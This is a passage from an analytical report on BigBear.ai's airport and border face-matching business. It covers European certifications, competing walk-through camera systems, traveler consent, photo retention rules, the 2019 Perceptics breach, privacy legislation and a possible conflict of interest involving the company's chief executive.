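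The approvals that followed in 2026 are stronger evidence because outside organizations did the testing. Roman reported in *Defense AI Heats Up* that the Netherlands' National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security approved the software in July after tests by TNO, a Dutch research institute. The software met Standard 1 of the European rules for automated detection of prohibited items and extra Dutch requirements. In November, the company announced in *BigBear.ai's Pangiam Threat Detection Receives Europe-Wide ECAC Certification for Airport Security Screening* (2026) that the European Civil Aviation Conference had certified the software to the same standard. The conference is an intergovernmental body that coordinates the testing of airport security equipment across Europe.

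*BigBear.ai (NYSE: BBAI) Joins Exclusive Two-Member Club* (Scott, 2026) reports that only one other independent software supplier has reached the European list. That would be a useful head start, although scanner manufacturers also develop their own detection software. Both approvals cover the software only with the DETECT 1000, a scanner from the American company SureScan. BigBear.ai would need a separate approval for the Smiths Detection machine. Certification allows airports to use a product but does not oblige them to buy it.

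CBP could also become a customer for this kind of software. It has begun to receive X-ray images of checked bags from some foreign airports so that its officers can examine them during the flight, and has been testing the process on flights from Sydney to Los Angeles. The Washington Examiner, which spoke to Diane Sabatino, who oversees the agency's ports of entry, reported that CBP was looking into using AI to find anomalies in the images. BigBear.ai's approvals are for cabin bags, so it would have to show that its software also works on checked luggage and on the scanners those foreign airports use.

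### Competitors and walk-through cameras

iProov is the most direct competitor in EPP. Biometric Update's *Enhanced Passenger Processing enters the fray at US airports* described the program as running on iProov's technology and did not present it as BigBear.ai's, which shows how easily a reader could credit either company with the whole program. In iProov's *On-the-Move Biometrics for Seamless Border Entry & Enhanced Passenger Processing*, the company says that its system identifies people as they walk, in under three seconds each, and succeeds on the first try more than 99 percent of the time. These are iProov's own figures. It also lists JFK's New Terminal One as a deployment, although that terminal will not open until 2027.

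CBP wants more of this walk-through matching, starting with Global Entry, its paid program for travelers vetted in advance. In June 2026, Cudahy reported on trials of cameras that verify members without making them stop at a kiosk (*Global Entry trials new camera capture tech at 6 major airports*, 2026). By August, the agency was using such cameras at seven airports, including O'Hare and Los Angeles, where BigBear.ai supplies EPP. In September, it asked for systems for 38 airport terminals to replace portals where travelers have to stop and line up their faces (Kimery, *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals*, 2026). In November, Philadelphia became the first airport to introduce a new Global Entry arrival process with facial comparison (Falconer, *Philadelphia International Airport first to deploy U.S. CBP’s new Global Entry arrival*, 2026).

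The September request does not directly threaten veriScan's existing sites, since Global Entry has its own lanes. It could bring BigBear.ai new work if the company can offer a suitable system. The risk is that once the cameras have worked well for Global Entry members, CBP will want the same system for all returning citizens. A tablet that each person has to stop in front of would then seem slow, and suppliers with working walk-through systems would have an advantage in replacing it.

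At departure gates, veriScan seems less likely to be replaced by cameras that can photograph people in motion. Passengers already line up there and pass the agent one at a time, so such cameras save less time. The airline also needs to know which passenger has boarded, which is simple when the camera photographs one person at a time.

Land borders pose a different problem, and CBP has been testing other companies' systems for them. In October 2025 it asked Homeland Security's research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate, for ways to confirm that pedestrians have left the country. The directorate invited six companies to show their systems at a test facility in Maryland in early 2026 and selected three for further work. NEC submitted two of them. Paravision, an American face recognition developer, submitted the third with AiFi, which makes software for tracking people in a space. The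 companies first installed prototypes in a replica of the border exit, then moved to the Progreso International Bridge in Texas that spring.

Edwards (2026), in *DHS Tests Facial Biometrics for Pedestrian Border Exit*, reported that the trial's cameras stood at different heights to suit people of different statures. The software built a three-dimensional model of the area, followed people through it and judged whether each face image was good enough for TVS to match. It had to work despite hats, sunglasses, umbrellas and darkness. NEC said that it captured high-quality images of thousands of pedestrians a day, and the head of CBP's biometrics office said that image capture "exceeded expectations in both day and night conditions." Neither statement covers how often TVS then identified the right person. Kimery (2026), in *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border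 biometric exit*, also covered the trial that October.

Matching faces is likely to be harder at a border bridge than at an airport gate. CBP receives no passenger list for people on foot, so it cannot prepare a gallery of a few hundred expected faces. It can compare a pedestrian with their passport photo, but it has to stop them to read the passport. The 2025 rule also mentions a local gallery of foreign nationals who often use the same crossing, which would leave out infrequent crossers.

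BigBear.ai was not among the companies selected for Progreso. It lost no current business as a result, because CBP has no permanent system for photographing pedestrians as they leave, and the trial was a demonstration rather than a purchase. But the trial gives NEC and Paravision experience with a part of the mandate that CBP has yet to fulfill. BigBear.ai's camera is built for one passenger at a time, so to compete there with it, the company would have to make pedestrians line up on the bridge or develop a different way of photographing them.

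## Consent, data and oversight

Most civil-liberties objections to face matching at the border concern CBP, which writes the rules and keeps the photos. They also affect BigBear.ai, because its equipment takes some of those photos and the use of that equipment depends on travelers and airports accepting the program.

### Who may refuse a photo

US citizens can refuse the photo and have a gate agent or CBP officer check their passport by hand, but foreign nationals generally cannot. The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, set these terms. Under its *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), refusing can lead officers to find a foreign national inadmissible or in violation of their immigration status. Dual citizens who present a foreign passport count as foreign nationals unless they can show they are also US citizens.

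CBP once considered photographing all citizens too, because running two procedures side by side is awkward. DHS says CBP has no plans "at this time" to require citizens to be photographed.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, argues in its *GAO Report* that the program unfairly burdens people who opt out. DHS replies that CBP and the airlines make every effort to avoid delaying these travelers. But it admits that some citizens have complained of being sent for extra inspection, or told they could not board, because they opted out.

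Biometric Update's *DHS expands biometric entry exit program* put the share of departing air travelers who opt out at 0.28 percent. At that rate, about 130 of the 46,600 passengers in BigBear.ai's Denver figures would have declined. The rate may be low because most travelers don't mind the photo, or because many don't know they can refuse it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found good reason to suspect that some travelers were not fully informed about CBP's use of facial recognition. GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020) reported that CBP's privacy notices were not always complete and that its signs were not always posted where travelers could see them. FCW's *CBP isn't alerting air travelers to biometrics collection, watchdog says* (2020) reported that some signs were blocked or obscured. CBP had also audited only one of its more than 20 airline partners for compliance with its privacy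 rules. GAO made five recommendations and has since closed them all.

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Complete, current privacy notices | Implemented; a new website lists locations and explains how to opt out |
| Signs at every location | Implemented; CBP surveyed its sites and began shipping new signs in August 2022 |
| A plan to audit partners | Implemented; CBP made ten assessments in fiscal years 2020 to 2022 |
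| A plan to photograph enough departing passengers | Not implemented; CBP dropped the requirement |
| Alerts when performance falls too low | Implemented; CBP set up automatic reports |

CBP dropped the photo requirement because it could not make airlines photograph everyone and had too few officers to cover every gate. DHS nevertheless wrote in 2025 that CBP had "addressed each recommendation." It also acknowledged that some locations may not have had adequate signs.

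GAO's criticisms concern CBP and its airline partners, not veriScan. CBP supplies the wording for signs at departure gates but does not manage those areas, so it relies on airports and airlines to display them. BigBear.ai could make refusing easier by putting the notice on veriScan's screen and giving gate agents a quick way to record a manual check. The company told passengers in a press release, *BigBear.ai Implements Biometric Boarding Solutions for Denver International Airport*, that they could opt out by speaking to an airline official or CBP officer as they approached the gate. Few passengers are likely to read the release before a flight, so signs and staff matter more.

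Some evidence about consent comes from security checkpoints run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI, surveyed hundreds of travelers for *Comply to Fly*, and 99 percent said that TSA officers had not told them they could opt out. When Senator Jeff Merkley tried to decline a scan at Washington's Reagan National Airport in 2023, an officer wrongly told him that it would cause a significant delay, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers target TSA facial recognition expansion*. Neither case involved veriScan or CBP, but both suggest that a right to refuse does little for travelers if the staff at the camera don't explain it correctly.

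Cameras that photograph people as they walk make consent even harder. CBP's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Traveler Verification Service* (2018) warned that travelers might not realize such a camera was photographing them. People have to stop and face a veriScan tablet, so the photo is obvious. If CBP replaces such tablets with walk-through systems, it will need better signs further from the camera.

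### Where a veriScan photo goes

After veriScan sends a photo to CBP's Traveler Verification Service (TVS), the government keeps it for a period that depends on the traveler's citizenship. The table follows CBP's 2018 assessment, which the agency has since amended. According to the 2025 regulation, the 12-hour limit for citizens still applies, and DHS keeps some biometric records for up to 75 years.

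| Who holds the photo | US citizens | Foreign nationals who must give biometrics |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, airport or equipment supplier | Must delete it once sent | Must delete it once sent |
| TVS | Up to 12 hours | Up to 12 hours |
| CBP's passenger-screening system | Not kept after verification | Up to 14 days |
| IDENT, DHS's biometric database | Not kept | Up to 75 years |

CBP keeps a record of each trip much longer than it keeps a citizen's photo. It holds this record, which contains no image, for 15 years for citizens and permanent residents and 75 years for other foreign nationals.

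The National Archives approved a records schedule that requires CBP to destroy citizens' photos within 12 hours. However, CBP can keep a citizen's photo that is linked to an enforcement record, and it stores photos of citizens who join programs such as Global Entry. Biometric Update also reported that CBP may keep a photo longer if the system mistakes a citizen for a foreigner or finds no matching passport photo. The publication estimated that this could affect thousands of images a day nationwide, based on false non-match rates of up to 3 percent. This estimate is probably too high, because a failed match normally leads to a passport check, which should establish that the traveler is a citizen.

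BigBear.ai must also follow CBP's rules on deleting photos. DHS says these rules bar vendors, systems integrators, airlines and airports from keeping the photos for their own business purposes. These partners must also let CBP audit their compliance.

According to the sign that CBP (2026) provides for boarding gates, airlines won't keep boarding photos for any purpose. But under the 2018 assessment, an airline could take a separate photo under its own agreement with customers if it posted a separate notice, and CBP would have no control over how the airline used that photo. HSToday reported that when CBP reviewed the program in 2022, no partner had told the agency of any plan to do this.

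By the time of that review, CBP had made six security assessments of partners' systems and found that none stored photos after matching. This is the best evidence that partners comply, but neither HSToday nor GAO names the systems CBP examined, so the assessments do not show that veriScan passed. CBP planned four more for fiscal year 2023. At that pace, assessing all 66 airports that now use face matching for departures would take more than 16 years, though one assessment might cover a system used at several airports, which would make it much faster.

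Papers, Please! (2020), a website that campaigns for travelers' rights, pointed out that GAO had mentioned no audits of airport operators, service providers or contractors. CBP's later plan partly addresses this by covering airports as well as airlines and including tests of the cameras and their connections to TVS, whoever made them.

These rules don't cover photos that never go to CBP. If BigBear.ai uses Trueface to identify truck drivers in Panama, for example, the customer's contract and Panamanian law would determine how long the images are kept. As the company sells face matching to more kinds of customers, CBP's rules will cover a smaller share of the data its products handle.

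### The breach at Perceptics

In 2019, hackers stole travelers' photos from Perceptics, a CBP subcontractor with no connection to BigBear.ai. The case shows that a contractor can end up with images it was never supposed to have. DHS OIG's *Review of CBP's Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020) reconstructs the incident.

CBP was testing cameras that photographed people in moving cars at the Anzalduas border crossing in Texas. It had hired Unisys, which hired Perceptics to install the cameras. At least three times between August 2018 and January 2019, Perceptics received permission to do maintenance at the site. Its staff did the work but also copied images to an unencrypted USB drive, took it to the company's office in Tennessee and loaded the images onto a server there. Unisys's investigation found that Perceptics wanted the images to improve its system's performance.

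Hackers broke into Perceptics' network by May 2019 and demanded 20 bitcoin. The company refused to pay, and the hackers posted more than 9,000 files on the dark web. The network held about 184,000 face images from the test, or roughly 100,000 without duplicates, and CBP found 19 of them among the posted files. The network also held 105,000 images of license plates from earlier work, some of which Perceptics had kept longer than the one year CBP allowed.

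CBP's contract required its contractors to report such incidents within an hour. Perceptics told Unisys, but Unisys did not immediately tell CBP, which learned of the breach from a news article about a week later.

CBP and the inspector general disagreed about who was to blame. Nextgov's *DHS watchdog weighs in on 2019 biometrics leak* (2020) reported that CBP's chief accountability officer blamed "a subcontractor who disregarded the terms of their contract." Perceptics' chief executive, John Dalton, wrote in HSToday that the company had acted within its contracts. The inspector general found that Perceptics had broken security rules but that CBP had also failed to protect the data, since it had left a USB port open and the images unencrypted. The inspector general's position is stronger than CBP's, because Perceptics' staff had completed their privacy training and signed the rules of behavior,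 and the contract contained the required clauses, but they still copied the images.

BigBear.ai has a similar incentive to keep photos, because photos from real airport gates, with their bad lighting and turned heads, would help improve Trueface. There is no evidence that BigBear.ai or Pangiam has kept any. veriScan also reduces the opportunity by sending each photo to CBP instead of collecting images on site for later analysis. But enforcing the rule against keeping photos still depends on technical controls and inspections.

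After the breach, CBP inspected a test facility in Virginia and equipment at four airports. The airports included Washington Dulles, where the airport authority developed veriScan, and Chicago O'Hare and Seattle, where BigBear.ai now supplies equipment. A more rigorous examination of three of the five sites found no stored traveler biometrics, but checks at Dulles and a Unisys laboratory led CBP to recommend blocking USB drives and encrypting network traffic. DHS OIG does not link those weaknesses to any particular product.

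CBP later restricted removable drives, expanded encryption and improved its logs of who handles image data. It suspended Perceptics from federal contracting in June 2019 but lifted the suspension within four months.

### Use by police and immigration agents

Civil-liberties groups also fear that photos taken to check passengers' identities will be used for other kinds of policing. CBP's own assessment supports part of this concern, describing the risk that the agency will use exit records for other purposes as only "partially mitigated." CBP can share information with federal, state and local authorities for purposes beyond its own mission, and authorized users of IDENT can search foreign nationals' records for their own law enforcement work. By 2020, IDENT held records on more than 250 million people, and DHS shared it with the Justice and Defense departments, according to DHS OIG.

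DHS says it uses these photos of US citizens only to verify identity. The short retention period makes this claim more credible, because CBP cannot search a photo it has deleted.

Since 2025, immigration agents have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people away from the border and search government records for matching faces. This is much closer to what critics feared than a passport check at a gate is. DHS lists NEC, not BigBear.ai, as the app's supplier.

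veriScan could still contribute indirectly, because photos of foreign passengers taken at departure gates can go into IDENT. But the contribution is narrower than it may first appear. A departure photo helps agents inside the United States only if the person comes back, so it matters most for permanent residents and frequent visitors. BigBear.ai's other main airport use, Enhanced Passenger Processing (EPP), photographs only returning US citizens. CBP's cameras for arriving foreign nationals probably matter more to this kind of search.

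CBP can also set different limits on how long it keeps photos from tests. It kept citizens' photos for up to 14 days in its 2017 airport trial, before adopting the much shorter limit. FedScoop's *CBP releases further details on biometrics for vehicle crossings* described a more recent trial at the Peace Bridge near Buffalo, in which CBP planned to photograph everyone visible in moving cars and keep the images for up to six months. FedScoop does not name any BigBear.ai product in that trial. If the company takes part in later trials, it may handle photos under looser rules than those at boarding gates.

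### Bills and state law

The main bill in Congress would do little to restrict veriScan. Six senators, three from each party, introduced the *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* on May 8, 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would require TSA to notify passengers before each use of face matching and obtain their express consent (The Lobby News, 2025). These limits concern TSA's checkpoints, whereas airports use veriScan mainly at departure gates and in CBP's arrivals area.

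EPIC (2025) supported the bill along with the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups, saying that TSA's face matching had few legal safeguards. Airports and technology suppliers objected. The American Association of Airport Executives argued in its *Airport Alert* (2025) that the bill would stifle plans for handling more passengers. The Senate Commerce Committee was due to consider the bill on July 30, 2025, but removed it from the agenda that day. Republican sources privately blamed pressure from TSA, according to Biometric Update's *Clash over TSA biometric expansion heats up as privacy bill derailed*.

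The bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. An earlier version, introduced in 2023, also never left committee.

BigBear.ai supplies EPP at Chicago O'Hare, which raises a more direct legal question under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. The act requires private companies to notify people in writing and get a written release before collecting a scan of their face. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, so damages across thousands of travelers could be large.

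The law exempts contractors working for a state agency or local government. Chicago owns O'Hare, so BigBear.ai would have a strong defense if it supplies the equipment under a contract with the city. But the company has not said who bought the equipment. The exemption does not mention federal contractors, so on its face it would not apply if BigBear.ai works for CBP.

BigBear.ai would then have other arguments, including that the law covers scans of facial geometry but excludes photographs. veriScan takes a photograph, and CBP's system computes the template. Courts have allowed claims over templates made from photographs, but in those cases the company being sued had made the template itself.

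Federal law might also override the state's. DHS says state laws must yield when they conflict with federal immigration law. That argument seems stronger at departure gates, where the government has a mandate to photograph foreign nationals. EPP handles only US citizens, who are free to decline, so asking for their written consent would not obviously conflict with the mandate. A court might still decide that a state cannot regulate how CBP inspects people at the border.

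Airlines have also worried about liability, and some commenters on the DHS regulation asked for legal protection against claims of discrimination or breaches of privacy. DHS refused to grant blanket protection and told airlines to work with their technology suppliers to seek certification under a law that limits liability for antiterrorism products. It added that this law was not designed for general privacy or discrimination claims. Airlines may therefore ask suppliers such as BigBear.ai to accept more of the risk in their contracts.

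A voluntary CBP test lets airlines use a TVS match to meet their duty to check passengers' identities. CBP (2025) extended the test to February 16, 2027. If it expired without a replacement, airlines would have less reason to install the cameras, which could reduce demand for the product.

### BigBear.ai's position and its ties to CBP

BigBear.ai presents face matching mainly as a way to make travel faster and more secure. In its *Form 10-K* for 2025, it says its software can authenticate people with "unmatched accuracy and efficiency." The last detailed NIST results for Trueface, from 2021, do not support that claim. The company does not discuss consent, retention or errors in describing its digital identity business, but it says these products are spreading beyond national security to any setting where verifying identity is valuable.

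The same filing describes the US government's AI strategy as favoring federal preemption and "prioritizing innovation over state ethics mandates." BigBear.ai presents this as part of the context in which it is well placed to win business. Preemption could help the company in a state such as Illinois, but it could also leave travelers more dependent on CBP's own policies, which the agency can change more easily than Congress can change a law.

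BigBear.ai's chief executive, Kevin McAleenan, headed CBP while it was building the departure program that veriScan serves. Airport Technology quoted him praising veriScan when Pangiam bought it in 2021, less than two years after he left government. Supporters can reasonably see his background as expertise, because he knows why earlier exit systems failed and what officers need from the equipment, partly because the 2018 audit of the airport trial went to him.

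There is also a serious case for a conflict of interest. CBP decides which cameras may connect to TVS and inspects how its partners handle photos. Its officials may find it harder to be strict with a company run by McAleenan, their former commissioner, and may hope for similar jobs themselves. McAleenan also led CBP when Perceptics copied the images from Texas, although the inspector general's findings concern the agency's controls, not his personal conduct.

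Federal law limits some of this risk. It permanently bars former officials from representing a company to the government on specific contracts they worked on, and it restricts former senior officials' contacts with their old agency for a year or two. It does not stop them from running a company that sells to that agency.

The risk of favoritism is probably lower at departure gates, because airports and airlines choose and pay for the cameras. The risk would be higher for EPP if CBP selects the suppliers. Records of who competed for each site and how the buyer compared them would be better evidence of favoritism than McAleenan's career alone.
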